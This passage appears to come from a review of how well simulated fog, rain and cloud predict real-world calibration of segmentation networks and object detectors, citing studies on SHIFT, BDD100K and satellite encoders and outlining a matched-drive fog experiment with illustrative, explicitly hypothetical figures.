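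The real fog figure probably depends on very few scenes, since BDD100K has almost no fog. The two columns also come from networks trained separately, one on each dataset. Part of the simulated rain error may come from the segmentation networks labelling a quarter of the sky in SHIFT's rain as "building", a mistake detectors can't make because they don't label sky.

Unlike the segmentation network, the detectors in SHIFT failed in fog and rain mostly by missing objects, because the shift pushed their confidence scores below the threshold. D-ECE leaves out missed objects, so a detector's calibration error in the same simulated weather might have risen far less than the segmentation network's, or fallen.

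The simulator also exaggerated the benefit of a remedy. Sun and colleagues compared the plain network with Monte Carlo dropout and with an ensemble:

| Average error over shifted conditions | Plain network | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT (simulated) | 45.2 | 19.7 | 18.0 |
| BDD100K (real) | 18.4 | 18.1 | 17.5 |

The methods rank in the same order in both rows, as the study reports. But an ensemble removes 60% of the error in the simulator and only 5% on real images, so the simulated result greatly overstates the benefit of using several networks.

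No study found so far compares the same detector's calibration in simulated and real weather. The closest is Kuzucu and colleagues' comparison of COCO-C with Obj45K, in which the simulated shift reduced accuracy as much as the real one but changed calibration far less. However, the real shift was a change of dataset, not weather.

Results on satellite images also suggest that calibration on clean images can be a poor guide to calibration under simulated damage. Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 pretrained image encoders on classification and segmentation under simulated cloud and other corruptions. On the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour channels, the calibration error on clean images was 0.023 for encoders pretrained on satellite images and 0.024 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under cloud at severity 3, which is moderate but the heaviest setting the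 study highlights, the errors rose to 0.44 for the satellite encoders and 0.25 for the photograph encoders.

 The simulated cloud therefore exposed a difference that the clean images had hidden, with the satellite-trained encoders faring worse.

Lehmann and colleagues classify their corruptions as near shifts, meaning the same scenes and sensors seen through cloud or sensor damage. They distinguish these from far shifts, such as a new region or a different sensor. Their corruptions can approximate near shifts, but a good result on them does not replace a test on real images from far shifts.

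### An experiment that would measure it

The missing test needs one detector, one camera and one stretch of road. The detector trains on clear images from elsewhere and then stays fixed, with an operating threshold chosen on clear images. The researchers photograph the same places in different conditions, and one team labels everything by the same rules:

| Image set | What it measures |
|---|---|
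| Clear photographs, first drive | The starting point |
| Clear photographs, second drive | How much results vary with traffic alone |
| The first drive with simulated fog | The change that the simulation predicts |
| Photographs in real fog | The change that happens |

The second clear drive matters because the traffic differs from one drive to the next. Without it, the effect of a quieter road on the foggy morning could be mistaken for an effect of the fog.

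ACDC's matched clear and bad-weather images supply much of the data needed to test this. A researcher would still need bounding boxes for both sets, a second clear-weather drive, and the distances a realistic fog model requires. They would also need the visibility on each foggy day to set the simulated fog to the same level.

The main result should be the signed gap, the average score minus precision. Suppose the gap is 0.03 on the first clear drive, 0.04 on the second, 0.11 in simulated fog and 0.06 in real fog. Compared with the first clear drive, the gap rises by 0.08 in simulated fog and 0.03 in real fog. Traffic could account for 0.01 of the real rise, since the two clear drives differ by that much. The simulation gets the direction right but overstates the rise by more than a factor of two. A developer relying on it might rule out fog that the vehicle could handle.

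Recall belongs beside the gap. Deshmukh and colleagues define successful transfer partly by two limits,

$$\text{Recall}_T \ge \text{Recall}_S - \epsilon, \qquad \text{ECE}_T \le \delta$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the source and target data. Recall here is the share of real objects that get at least one candidate box, and the tolerances $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ come from the application. If the developer fixes both tolerances in advance, the experiment can also answer a practical question: whether simulated and real fog lead to the same decision about the detector.

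The test should include at least a one-stage detector, a two-stage detector and a transformer, because testing one detector would answer the question only for that detector. In simulated fog, for example, the calibration of FCOS and Faster R-CNN changed in opposite directions. Testing several detectors would also show whether the simulation ranks them correctly by calibration. Each should run with its raw scores and again with a calibrator fitted on the clear images. Such calibrators held up well in simulated fog, but nobody knows whether they would in real fog on the same road.

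Images from one morning share the same fog, so researchers should spread their photographs over as many foggy days as they can and estimate uncertainty by resampling whole drives.
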